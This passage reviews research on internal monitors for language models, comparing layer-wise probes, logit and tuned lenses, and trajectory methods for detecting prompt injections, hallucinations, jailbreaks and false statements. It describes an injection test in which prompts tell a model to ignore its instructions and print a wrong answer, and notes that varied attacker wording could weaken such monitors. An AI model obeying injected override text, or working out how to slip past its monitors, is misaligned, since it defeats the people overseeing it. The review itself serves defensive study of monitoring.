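### Prompt injections

Belrose and colleagues tested one such case. They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks and added a sentence to some prompts that told the model to ignore its instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the tuned lens's log-probability of every answer option at every layer. They then tested whether an outlier detector trained only on normal prompts could pick out the ones with the added sentence.

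Their baseline used a single layer. It took the activation in the middle of the model and measured how far it was from the activations of normal prompts, with an adjusted form of the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the fact that activations vary more in some directions than in others. The table gives AUROCs, using the same outlier detector (local outlier factor) for both lenses:

| Task | Tuned lens, all layers | Logit lens, all layers | Activation at middle layer |
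|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The single-layer method, in the last column, matches the tuned lens's perfect scores on five tasks, is far ahead on MC TACO, and has the higher average, 0.89 against 0.87. The tuned lens has a clear advantage only on ARC-Challenge, where the plain logit lens does about as well as the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, since the single-layer method uses thousands of numbers from one layer and the tuned lens method uses a few numbers from every layer.

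The test also favours the baseline because every injection used the same sentence apart from the wrong answer it named. A monitor could therefore succeed by detecting unusual text, and an activation contains more information about the text than a few answer probabilities do. The gap might narrow if attackers varied their wording.

### False demonstrations

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied a milder form of pressure. They gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and consistently swapped the labels in some prompts. They then used the logit lens to track accuracy through the layers of 11 models on 14 datasets. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were correct or false. It diverged at a "critical layer", after which accuracy with false examples declined.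 For GPT-J, the divergence began between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset.

Removing the late layers recovered some of the accuracy lost to false labels. When Halawi and colleagues cut everything after layer 16 of GPT-J, its accuracy with false labels rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, while its accuracy with correct labels fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Removing just the late attention heads worked nearly as well. This suggests that late heads attend to the labels in the examples and copy them. Removing five such heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false examples across the datasets.

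GPT-J is the most striking case. For two other models in the same comparison, cutting the late layers raised accuracy from 42.0% to 44.6% and from 45.2% to 46.1%, with standard errors of about 1.5 points on each figure. These figures measure accuracy over a dataset, and Halawi and colleagues didn't test whether a late change of prediction on one question reveals that the prompt contains false labels. Their result makes it plausible that a monitor based on where predictions settle could detect this kind of pressure, and Belrose and colleagues cite it as the motivation for their injection test.

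### Agreement between layers

A monitor can also count how many layers agree with the final answer. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, define

agreement = (number of layers below the last whose prediction matches the final one) / (L − 1)

Two sequences of predictions can have the same agreement, the fraction of earlier layers that match the last one, but settle at different depths. If the predictions at six successive layers are A, B, C, C, C, C, agreement is 3/5 because layers 3, 4 and 5 match layer 6, and the prediction settles at layer 3. The sequence C, A, C, A, C, C also has an agreement of 3/5, but it doesn't settle until layer 5.

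Xie and colleagues had Llama 2 and Mistral models reason step by step and then answer "True" or "False", and they read each layer's prediction at the answer token. The plain logit lens was misleading here too. On one dataset, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% for every question, so they rebalanced each layer's predictions to an even split between "True" and "False". After that, wrong answers tended to have lower agreement. In one logic puzzle, agreement was 0.875 for a valid chain of reasoning and 0.656 for a chain with an invented step.

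To see whether this was useful, they sampled 40 chains per question and let agreement weight the votes. The table gives average accuracy over four datasets, next to an alternative that weights votes by the output's confidence, the gap between its two most probable tokens:

| Model | Plain vote | Weighted by output confidence | Weighted by agreement | Agreement with tuned layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
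| Llama-2-7B | 61.8% | 62.2% | 62.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 68.9% | 69.9% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 74.9% | 76.1% | 76.8% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 81.1% |

Agreement beat output confidence by 0.2 to 1.2 points. When the models instead split each problem into simpler sub-problems, output confidence was slightly better on three of the four datasets. So the middle layers add little to what the last layer shows, unless someone learns how much weight to give each layer. Learning the weights took 500 labelled examples per dataset, but weights learned on one dataset worked about as well on the other three.

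### Unanswerable questions

Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, look for questions that a given passage can't answer, which tempt a model to invent something. At each layer they use the model's output step to measure how surprising the words of the question are, once with the passage in front of them and once without. The difference is the information that the passage supplies at that layer:

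I(l) = H(question, no passage) − H(question, with passage)

H is the average surprise per token, in bits. Their score is the sum of I(l) over all layers, and low scores suggest an unanswerable question. In a comparison with probes from earlier work, which read only the first or the last layer, accuracy without any added instruction was as follows:

| Monitor | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
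| Sum over all layers | 74.8% | 55.9% |
| Last layer | 51.8% | 55.2% |
| First layer | 26.1% | 17.0% |

The lead is large on SQuAD but almost zero on Natural Questions. The 17% accuracy in the bottom row is odd. If the task is a choice between two classes, reversing that probe's answers would make it right 83% of the time, better than anything else in the table. Either these aren't ordinary two-way accuracies or the baseline has a fault. The comparison also leaves out the middle layers, although Kim and colleagues report that layer 6 alone separates answerable from unanswerable questions well. They prefer the sum because individual layers were unstable.

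Kim and colleagues' score is a plain sum over layers, so it would be the same if the layers came in a different order, and it doesn't measure when a prediction settles. It supports reading predictions at many depths, which is a weaker claim than that we should measure where they settle.

### Deep-thinking tokens

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of settling depth, and its result complicates the use of late settling as an alarm. The paper calls a token "deep-thinking" if its logit-lens prediction first comes within a distance of 0.5 of the final prediction in roughly the last 15% of layers. A token counts as settled from the first time its prediction comes that close, even if the prediction moves away again. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of deep-thinking tokens in an answer.

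On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, answers with a higher ratio were more often correct. Chen and colleagues sorted the sampled answers into five bins by ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.687 across eight model variants and four benchmarks, compared with 0.605 for the best confidence measure they computed from the output alone and −0.594 for answer length.

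Correlations from only five points are very noisy. Two unrelated quantities would give a correlation beyond ±0.5 about two times in five. The deep-thinking ratio correlated positively with accuracy in 30 of the 32 combinations, so the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, but the ratio's lead of 0.08 over output confidence could be. The relationship was also weaker at a threshold of 0.25 than at 0.5.

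This seems to contradict Xie and colleagues, who found that early agreement went with correct answers, but the two studies measure different tokens. Xie and colleagues read only the final "True" or "False", after the reasoning was complete, while Chen and colleagues count every token in the chain. In one example from Chen and colleagues, words like "and" and "is" settle early, while numbers after an equals sign settle late. A chain with a high ratio might therefore contain more calculation and less filler. If so, a good answer could have many late-settling tokens in its reasoning and still have a conclusion that settles early.

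### Reversals between layers

Instead of asking when a prediction settles, Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, look for layers that undo what the previous layer did. They take the change in the predicted probabilities at each layer and compare its direction with that of the change before:

Δ(l) = p(l) − p(l−1)

reversal score = cos( Δ(l), Δ(l−1) )

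If Canberra's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then falls to 0.4, with Sydney getting the rest, the answer changes to Sydney and the score at the last step is −1. A drop from 0.8 to only 0.79 would also score −1, even though the answer stays the same, because a cosine ignores the size of the changes.

When the score at a layer in the upper half falls below −0.15, the DeLask method blends that layer's activation with the previous layer's. On Llama-3-8B this raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 39.7% to 41.7%. Thresholds of −0.10 and −0.20 gave 40.3% and 40.6%, so part of the gain probably comes from having picked the best threshold on the test questions. The blend is supposed to lean further towards the earlier layer when the reversal is stronger, but at the published setting each layer's share is always between 49.7% and 50.3%, so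 in practice DeLask averages the two activations.

DeLask is designed to prevent hallucinations, and Li and colleagues don't report how well the reversal score would detect them. They argue that hallucinations mostly arise in the deep layers, since skipping some of those layers improves accuracy. *HalluZig* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It detects hallucinations from topological features of a model's layers, and in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using only the first 70% of the layers gave over 98% of the detection score from using all of them. Both findings can be right if the middle layers already show that the model lacks the answer and the late layers then determine which wrong word it writes. In that case, a monitor that relies on late reversals would be using the less informative layers.

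### Hard questions and rare words

The main objection to all these measures is that late settling may mark a hard question or an unusual word rather than a fault. Plenty of evidence links late settling to difficulty. Belrose and colleagues compared the depth at which Pythia 12B's multiple-choice answers settle with how late in training each answer became fixed. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks they list, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. On one task, switching from the tuned lens to the plain lens changed the correlation from 0.59 to −0.34, so the choice of lens can reverse the conclusion.

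Word frequency has a similar effect. Gupta and colleagues found that early predictions tend to be common words, so a common word can be right from the start, while a rare name has to replace an earlier prediction. This is a particular problem for hallucination monitors, because invented facts occur in names, dates and figures, and correct ones would also settle late. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026), tokens of all kinds settled late in most of the six open models tested, so late settling would do little to distinguish faulty tokens. However, Hu used the plain logit lens, which works poorly on early layers, and this may account for some of the late settling.

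Xie and colleagues report even clearer evidence that conflict between layers is different from error. Step-by-step reasoning made their models more accurate but lowered the agreement between layers. A monitor with a fixed threshold on agreement would therefore raise more alarms even though the answers had improved.

Comparing several answers to the same question controls for difficulty. Chen and colleagues sampled 48 answers to each problem, kept the half with the highest deep-thinking ratios, and took a majority vote. Across two models and four benchmarks, this always did at least as well as a vote among all 48 answers, and it beat selecting answers by output confidence in seven of the eight cases. On one mathematics benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B scored 94.7% this way, compared with 92.7% using all the answers and 87.3% selecting by confidence. The researchers computed the ratio on only the first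 50 tokens of each answer, long before most of the reasoning, so it is unclear what the ratio measures. But difficulty alone can't explain the result, and a monitor that treated late settling as a fault would have thrown out the better half of the answers.

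## Do more layers add information, or only spare the choice of one?

A monitor that reads every layer can beat one that reads a single layer for at least three reasons. Some evidence may exist only at certain depths because later layers overwrite it. Combining many readings of the same evidence may reduce noise. And a probe with more weights can fit more patterns, whichever layers its inputs come from. Only the first reason would make the extra layers hard to replace. If the gain comes from reducing noise, a few layers may capture most of it, and if it comes from the extra weights, a larger probe on one layer might do just as well.

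### Evidence that later layers erase

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes overwriting in a small transformer called GELU-4L. One component adds a vector b to the residual stream, later components use it, and another component then removes it by adding roughly −b. The paper measures how much of b is left in the stream h at each layer:

share of b remaining = (h · b) / ‖b‖²

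If b is (2, 0) and the stream is (2, 3), the share is 1. If a later layer adds (−2, 0), the stream becomes (0, 3) and the share falls to 0. A probe for b above that layer then detects nothing.

If a layer erases a signal, that alone is only a reason to probe an earlier layer. A monitor needs several layers when no single layer contains all the signs it is meant to detect. For example, if invented citations were detectable only in layers 8 to 12 and invented dates only in layers 20 to 26, a probe on any single layer would miss at least one of them.

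### How much noise averaging removes

By the formula given earlier for ensembles, averaging k equally noisy probes multiplies the error variance by r + (1 − r)/k, where r is the correlation between their errors. In a model with 28 layers, averaging all of them multiplies the variance by 0.81 if r is 0.8 and by 0.33 if r is 0.3. To see what this does to detection, assume that the scores follow bell curves and that every layer alone has an AUROC of 0.90:

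| Correlation between layers | AUROC, 5 layers averaged | AUROC, 28 layers averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.973 | 0.988 |
| 0.8 | 0.919 | 0.923 |
| 0.97 | 0.903 | 0.903 |

When the correlation is high, five layers give almost all the benefit of 28. Real layers aren't equally good, so averaging all of them can also do worse than using the best one.

### No new facts, but easier ones to read

The model computes each layer from the layers below it. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that processing a variable can never add information to it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) discusses the odd consequence that a language model's representation of a sentence contains no more information about any task than the sentence itself. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that it usually doesn't contain less either, because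 for almost all settings of a transformer's weights, different prompts lead to different activation vectors at the last token. In principle, one such vector identifies the whole prompt, and the prompt determines the activations at every other layer.

For a token in the middle of a text, a higher layer can hold facts that a lower one lacks, because attention keeps copying in information from earlier tokens, though those facts were already in the text.

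A linear probe can't work out a prompt from a vector. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information by what an observer with limited computing power can do with it, and under that definition computation can create information. Suppose a statement is false when exactly one of two features, x and y, is present, where each is 0 or 1. No weighted sum of x and y separates the false statements from the true ones. If the next layer adds the product xy to the stream, then x + y − 2xy equals 1 for every false statement and 0 for every true one. The product adds no facts, because it follows from x and y, but the linear probe can't separate the statements without it.

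The useful question is therefore whether the other layers make anything readable that the best layer doesn't. *Conditional probing* (2021) offers a way to measure this. Researchers train one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline joined with the extra activations, and compare them:

usable information added = loss(best layer) − loss(best layer joined with the others)

The paper uses the method to compare layers, with the identity of each token as the baseline. The best layer can also serve as the baseline.

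### Every single-layer probe is also an all-layer probe

A linear probe on joined activations has a set of weights for each layer. Setting all of them to zero except those for layer m turns it into the single-layer probe on layer m. The all-layer probe therefore can't have a higher loss than the best single-layer probe if labels are unlimited, training finds the best weights, and the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. It can do worse if any of these conditions fails. An equal-weight average of separate probes has no such guarantee, because it can't give a bad layer a weight of zero.

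Probes can overfit even with thousands of labels. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, trained probes on 15,090 labelled answers to find claims that the source documents don't support. Each probe read 2,048 to 5,120 numbers from one middle layer of a separate model. The AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training data than on the test data. Compressing the activations to 512 numbers before training reduced the gap to between 0.009 and 0.013, and a stronger penalty on large weights worked about as well. A probe that reads dozens of layers needs at least as much compression or regularization.

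In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), joining three adjacent layers lowered the average AUROC of linear probes from 0.964 to 0.956. The joined probe could have matched any of the three single-layer probes by giving the other two layers zero weight, so missing information can't explain the drop. Both kinds of probe used the same learning rate and ten passes through the data, and the joined probe, which is larger, may have needed different settings.

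### From 32 labels to a million

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how the comparison changes with the number of labels and the size of the model. Public safety datasets were mostly too small or too easy for this. On 14 of them, a classifier that only looks at which words and word pairs occur had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets out of minimal pairs, two texts that are identical except for the part that decides the label:

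| Dataset | What differs within a pair |
|---|---|
| Truth | A factual statement has the right answer or somebody else's |
| Sycophancy | The assistant agrees with a user's true or false claim |
| Policy violation | The same content appears with a rule it breaks or one it doesn't |
| General harm | A request is harmful or has a harmless twin in similar words |
| Jailbreak | Those two requests appear inside the same jailbreak text |
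| Prompt injection | Those two requests appear inside the same email, web page or tool output |

The experiment used 20 base models (models without chat training) from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, two kinds of probe were trained at ten label counts from 32 to a million, three times each, and tested on 36,000 examples. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one token at one layer, usually chosen from five depths. The all-layer probe follows the design Anthropic uses for Claude. It joins the activations of every layer, scores every token, and takes the highest smoothed score.

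Both probes follow two laws. Let E be the probe error, 1 − AUROC, and N the model's size in billions of parameters. With a million labels,

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

For the all-layer probe on the truth dataset with Qwen2.5 models, A is 0.147 and α is 0.216, so doubling the size of the model reduces the error by about 14%. With fewer labels, the error lies somewhere between guessing and this floor:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

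D is the number of labels and B is 3,427. With the 7B model, which has 7.62 billion parameters, and 10,000 labels, the floor is 0.095 and the last fraction is 0.11, so 11% of the distance from guessing to the floor remains. The predicted error is 0.14, which is an AUROC of 0.86. The last-token probe improves more gradually, so its law raises both B and D√N to a power g. For the same models and task, g is 0.61 and B is 304.

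The laws predict fairly well. When Wu and Wei fitted them on a family's smaller models, the laws predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. For Qwen2.5-32B on the truth dataset, they predicted that the all-layer probe would overtake the last-token probe at 9,300 labels, and it did so at 9,100.

The next table gives the results for all seven Qwen2.5 models on that dataset. The "halfway" columns show how many labels each probe needs to get halfway from guessing to its own floor:

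| Model | Best single layer | Weights, last-token / all-layer | Halfway, last-token / all-layer | All-layer probe first ahead at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16 of 24 | 896 / 21,504 | 1,788 / 8,177 | 31,623 labels |
| 1.5B | 18 of 28 | 1,536 / 43,008 | 395 / 2,036 | 31,623 labels |
| 3B | 27 of 36 | 2,048 / 73,728 | 127 / 975 | 31,623 labels |
| 7B | 19 of 28 | 3,584 / 100,352 | 99 / 2,132 | 31,623 labels |
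| 14B | 31 of 48 | 5,120 / 245,760 | 65 / 846 | 10,000 labels |
| 32B | 45 of 64 | 5,120 / 327,680 | 63 / 1,356 | 10,000 labels |
| 72B | 64 of 80 | 8,192 / 655,360 | 15 / 243 | 10,000 labels |

With few labels, the last-token probe beats the all-layer probe on every model. Its largest lead is 0.28 AUROC, on the 72B model with 32 labels. With a million labels, the all-layer probe leads by 0.08 on the 0.5B model but by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models.

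The best single layer is always 64% to 80% of the way up the model. With 100,000 labels, its AUROC was 0.018 higher than the last layer's on the 72B model and about 0.085 higher on the two smallest models. On the largest model, picking a good layer instead of the last one helps more than reading all the layers.

The all-layer probe does worse early on, as one would expect when a probe has many more weights and few labels. But the number of weights can't be all that matters, because the all-layer probe on the 72B model has 30 times as many weights as the one on the 0.5B model and gets halfway with about a thirtieth of the labels. Presumably the larger model represents truth in a way that is easier to read.

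Having more layers to read is also not why all-layer probes work better on larger models. Wu and Wei found three pairs of models with the same number of layers but different sizes. Across the six tasks, the all-layer probe's error was typically about 30% lower on the larger model of a pair, as the law predicts from the parameter counts. In 22 of the 30 combinations of task and model family, the last-token probe's error fell faster with model size than the all-layer probe's did.

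### Layers or tokens?

These leads can't show what the extra layers contribute, because the all-layer probe also reads every token, while the probe it is compared with reads only one. The signal that a statement is false might be clearest at the wrong name, several tokens before the end.

Wu and Wei tested the effect of using more tokens separately on three of the models. They trained a probe on one layer that learns how much weight to give each of the last 64 tokens. With 100 labels, this probe did worse than one using only the last token, by 0.028 on the 1.5B model, 0.057 on the 7B model and 0.065 on the 32B model. With 10,000 labels, it did better by 0.046, 0.040 and 0.025. Adding tokens at a single layer therefore produces the same pattern as the all-layer probe, which also does worse with few labels and better with many.

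Reading more tokens might even explain the all-layer probe's whole lead on the larger models. On the 7B model with 10,000 labels, the all-layer probe had not yet overtaken the last-token probe, while the one-layer probe on 64 tokens beat the last-token probe by 0.040. On the 32B model with a million labels, the 64-token probe led by 0.008 and the all-layer probe by less than 0.005. Wu and Wei scored the 64-token probes on a smaller test set, so this second difference is too small to show which probe is better. The 0.08 lead on the 0.5B model remains unexplained, because they didn't try the 64-token probe there.

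They also gave the last-token probe more weights, but not activations from more layers, by replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network. With a million labels, this lowered the average AUROC over 13 models by 0.001 to 0.004. A larger probe evidently doesn't help when its only input is one activation. Extra weights might still help when the probe also has extra inputs, and they could account for some of the gain in Anthropic's tests on Claude Sonnet 4, where every probe combined tokens in the same way.

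### Several layers at one token

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, come closer to isolating the effect of layers, because all their probes read only the last token. They took correct and hallucinated texts from three existing datasets, ran them through three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and compared ways to use the layers:

| Layers used | Average AUROC |
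|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Best single layer | 0.952 |
| Five layers, averaged | 0.954 |
| All layers, averaged | 0.944 |
| All layers, combined by attention (CLAP) | 0.928 |
| Three layers, joined | 0.870 |

Lee and colleagues chose the five layers by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training data and tests on the rest. The chosen layers are usually next to each other. Their average beats the best single layer by 0.002. Under the noise formula, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.97 between the layers' errors. The true correlation is probably a little lower, because the formula assumes all five layers are equally good.

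Across 25 models and three datasets, the five-layer average matched or beat the best single layer in 72 of 75 cases. That makes it a safe way to avoid choosing a layer, but these results give little evidence that the other layers contain information the best one lacks.

The score of 0.870 for three joined layers is hard to believe, because one of them, the middle layer, scores 0.941 alone. The joined probe could have matched that by giving the other two layers zero weight. With thousands of labels available, a drop this large suggests that the probe was badly fitted.

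The experiment also used only ready-made texts, which the models read but didn't write. When Lee and colleagues applied a direction learned from such texts to answers that a Qwen model had written, the AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. They also didn't test a plain linear probe on the joined activations of every layer.

Some other tasks do seem to benefit from more layers. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict how many tokens a model still had to write. Its all-layer probe had a lower average error than the probe on any single layer of Qwen3-4B, so choosing a better layer could not have closed the gap. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) found that joining layers significantly improved probes for the numbers a model was about to predict. A quantity with many possible values may be harder for a probe to predict than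 a yes-or-no label, though in both papers the probe that joined layers also had more weights.

### The trouble with the "best" layer

Researchers often find the best single layer by testing every layer and reporting the highest score, which favours layers that score well by chance. Suppose 28 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and chance shifts each measured score by about 0.01. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 28 scores would be about 0.92 on average. But the layers are tested on the same examples, so their errors tend to be correlated and the bias is smaller.

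In language models, the bias from reporting the best layer's score tends to be small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the highest accuracy among 12 layers with the accuracy of a layer chosen on held-out data, and the highest was too high by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. When Lee and colleagues repeated their analysis with stricter cross-validation, their estimates changed by at most 0.010. Errors of this size matter little for an AUROC of 0.95, but they could account for a lead of 0.002.

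The bias can be much larger elsewhere. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models of brain recordings, found that choosing the layer on test data raised the peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine of 36 cases, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the model's output but did worse once the researchers chose the layer on separate data.

Several layers often score so closely that the position of the best one means little. In most of the models for which *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) lists scores, the top three candidate layers differed by less than 0.005 on its measure, a partial correlation. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports every layer because the choice of a single one would otherwise depend on ties. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) handles such cases by taking the earliest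 layer whose AUROC on held-out data, minus 0.5, is at least 95% of the best layer's AUROC minus 0.5. If the highest AUROC is 0.90, the rule takes the earliest layer with at least 0.88.

Choosing the single layer on test data makes the extra layers look less useful than they are. More often, papers that propose multi-layer monitors compare an all-layer probe with the last layer alone, which overstates the benefit of the extra layers.

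### The missing comparison

The two probes in Wu and Wei's main experiment fill two opposite corners of a table:

| | Last token | Every token |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | Their last-token probe | Only the 64-token test |
| All layers | Not tested | Their all-layer probe |

Testing the remaining combinations of layers and tokens on the same test set would separate the effect of layers from the effect of tokens. In each comparison, the single-layer and multi-layer probes would have to combine tokens in the same way, and the researchers would have to choose the single layer on held-out data.

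The probes should also be the same size. For the 7B model, one could compress the 100,352 joined activations to 3,584 numbers without labels, so that the all-layer probe has as many weights as the single-layer one. If the all-layer probe still does better, its lead isn't due to extra weights. Losing the lead would be harder to interpret, because the compression may also have removed useful evidence.

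Averaging separate probes would help distinguish noise from overwriting. If averaging probes from a few neighbouring layers works as well as joining all the layers, the extra layers are probably only cancelling noise. If the joined probe still does better and its lead depends on layers that are far apart, different depths probably hold different evidence. The experiment would need to be run with several label counts, since the result with 1,000 labels can be the opposite of the result with a million.

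## Does the order of the layers matter?

Most all-layer monitors don't use the order of the layers. A linear probe on the joined activations, the small network on top of the ICR scores, and MTK would all work just as well if someone renumbered a model's layers in the same way for every text. These monitors have to tell the layers apart, but they don't depend on layer 12 coming between layers 11 and 13. A monitor that subtracts each layer from the next, or reads the layers one after another, does depend on the order.

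### What subtraction removes

A linear probe on displacements has one set of weights, u(l), for each step between layers:

s = Σ u(l) · (h(l+1) − h(l))

With three layers there are two steps, and multiplying out gives

s = −u(1) · h(1) + (u(1) − u(2)) · h(2) + u(2) · h(3)

This is an ordinary linear probe on the joined activations, with weights −u(1), u(1) − u(2) and u(2). The weights add up to zero because each u appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and this holds for any number of layers.

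It also works in reverse. Take any joined probe whose weights w(l) sum to zero across layers, and set

u(l) = −(w(1) + w(2) + … + w(l))

The displacement probe with these weights gives the same scores. So linear probes on displacements are exactly the joined probes whose weights sum to zero, and subtracting the layers adds no information.

Subtracting one layer from another does remove some information. Adding the same vector c to every layer changes a joined probe's score by c · Σ w(l), which is zero if the weights sum to zero. A displacement probe's weights do, so its score doesn't depend on anything that stays constant across layers. That helped in the earlier example of lies on two topics, where subtraction cancelled the effect of the topic. But the same difference would be useless for a monitor meant to recognize topic B, because it is 0 for honest answers on either topic.

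"Constant" here means constant over the layers that the monitor reads. If layer 10 adds a signal that a statement is false and later layers don't change it, a monitor that starts at layer 1 picks up one large change between layers, but one that starts at layer 11 picks up none. This could affect DRIFT, a hallucination detector in *PARALLAX* (2026) that uses differences between layers 60% to 85% of the way up the model. The paper includes a suitable control, DRIFT-concat, which joins activations from those upper layers without subtracting them.

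A neural network that receives all the activations could learn to do the subtraction itself, but it may not if data is limited, especially when the steps are small compared with the activations. A monitor trained on the steps can therefore perform differently from one trained on the raw activations.

### Truth as a Trajectory

Damirchi and colleagues ran the most direct tests of these choices. They began with simple measures of a path: step length, the change in step length, the change in that change, total arc length and two kinds of curvature. On four sets of reasoning questions, they used the answer key to find the rules based on these measures that best picked out the right answers. Step length did best on Llama-3.1-8B, but no measure consistently matched the model's own accuracy when it chose the most probable answer. The measures were even less consistent on Qwen2.5-14B. Chain-of-Embedding,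 which also relies on step lengths, was similarly unreliable across models.

One of the curvature measures, "directional curvature", has a misleading name. It is the cosine of the angle between successive steps, so a high value means a straight path, but the paper describes high values as abrupt turns. In the earlier toy example, path B never turns and scores 1, the maximum, while path A turns at right angles and scores 0.

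Their main method, TaT, instead learns which patterns to use, with an LSTM (long short-term memory network) that processes a sequence one item at a time and updates a running memory. The LSTM processes all of one token's displacements before moving to the next token, so a 60-token text in a 32-layer model takes 1,920 steps. A linear classifier then turns the final memory into a probability that the answer is correct.

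The tasks are mostly multiple-choice questions on science, common sense and short stories. For each candidate answer, the language model reads the question followed by that answer, and the monitor scores the result. Damirchi and colleagues trained each monitor on one dataset and tested it on eight others. The table gives average accuracy on those eight for Llama-3.1-8B, after training on each of three datasets:

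| Monitor | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, middle layer, last token | 70.5% | 71.0% | 65.1% |
| LSTM on displacements (TaT) | 79.3% | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| LSTM on raw activations | 83.6% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| Displacements without order | 73.2% | 72.8% | 72.7% |
| LSTM, one layer across tokens | 70.4% | 70.8% | not tested |
| LSTM, last token across layers | 73.7% | 76.1% | not tested |

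TaT also beat the linear probe after training on each of five other datasets, by 0.8 to 6.3 points. On Qwen2.5-14B, which was tested on fewer datasets, TaT's average lead was 8.9 to 16.7 points.

Subtraction explains little of this. The LSTM on raw activations scores 4.3 points higher than TaT after training on ARC-Challenge, about the same after ARC-Easy, and 7 points lower after OpenBookQA. Over the three training sets, TaT averages 77.5% and the raw version 76.7%. Damirchi and colleagues suggest that OpenBookQA differs because its prompts include a relevant fact before the question, and the raw version may learn to rely on the wording of that fact. This fits the algebra, since subtraction should help when the constant part is misleading. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and with only three training sets it's hard to rule out chance.

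### How strong is the comparison?

The linear probe is a weak baseline. It has about 4,100 parameters and reads one vector, while the LSTM has 4.76 million parameters and reads every token at every layer. A bigger network on the same single vector, or a probe that pools tokens at one layer, would have been a useful comparison.

Choosing a different layer would not have closed the gap between the linear probe and TaT. Damirchi and colleagues trained linear probes at each of the top 16 layers. After training on ARC-Challenge, the middle-layer probe averaged 71.0% over all nine datasets, including the one it was trained on. The best of the 16 layers averaged 71.9%, compared with 79.6% for TaT. The best layer also scored below TaT after training on ARC-Easy (73.8% against 77.8%) and OpenBookQA (69.2% against 78.4%).

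Some of TaT's lead comes from a suspicious result on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. TaT scored 96.9% on BoolQ after training on ARC-Challenge, but only 85.1% after training on BoolQ itself. Training on science questions shouldn't work that much better than training on BoolQ, so the detector may have relied on clues in how the answers were formatted. Without BoolQ, TaT's lead over the linear probe after training on ARC-Challenge shrinks from 8.8 points to 4.2.

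After training on ARC-Easy, TaT's entire lead over the linear probe comes from BoolQ and StoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending for a story. On the other six datasets, the linear probe is slightly ahead, with 73.3% to TaT's 72.9%. BoolQ doesn't affect the gains on Qwen2.5-14B, because that comparison left it out.

The datasets also supplied all the answers. A hallucination monitor has to judge what a model writes, and a model may process its own mistakes differently from wrong answers it is given. Damirchi and colleagues leave model-generated reasoning to future work.

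### Taking the grid apart

The last three rows of the table are more relevant to the question of order. Restricting the LSTM to one layer removes all of its advantage over the linear probe. Restricting it to the last token lowers its score by 5.6 points after training on ARC-Challenge but by only 0.2 after training on ARC-Easy. Depth therefore seems to matter more for TaT than the sequence of tokens.

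The one-layer version is at a disadvantage, though, because TaT's inputs are displacements. With a single layer, the input contains only what that layer adds to each token, whereas the layer's raw activations would also include everything earlier layers had added. Even on new questions from ARC-Challenge, the dataset it was trained on, the one-layer version scored 67.0%, compared with 75.3% for the linear probe. A fairer test of depth would give the LSTM one layer's raw activations for every token.

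To test the effect of order, Damirchi and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each displacement separately and averages the results. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 3.6 to 6.1 points. They conclude that the order of the updates matters.

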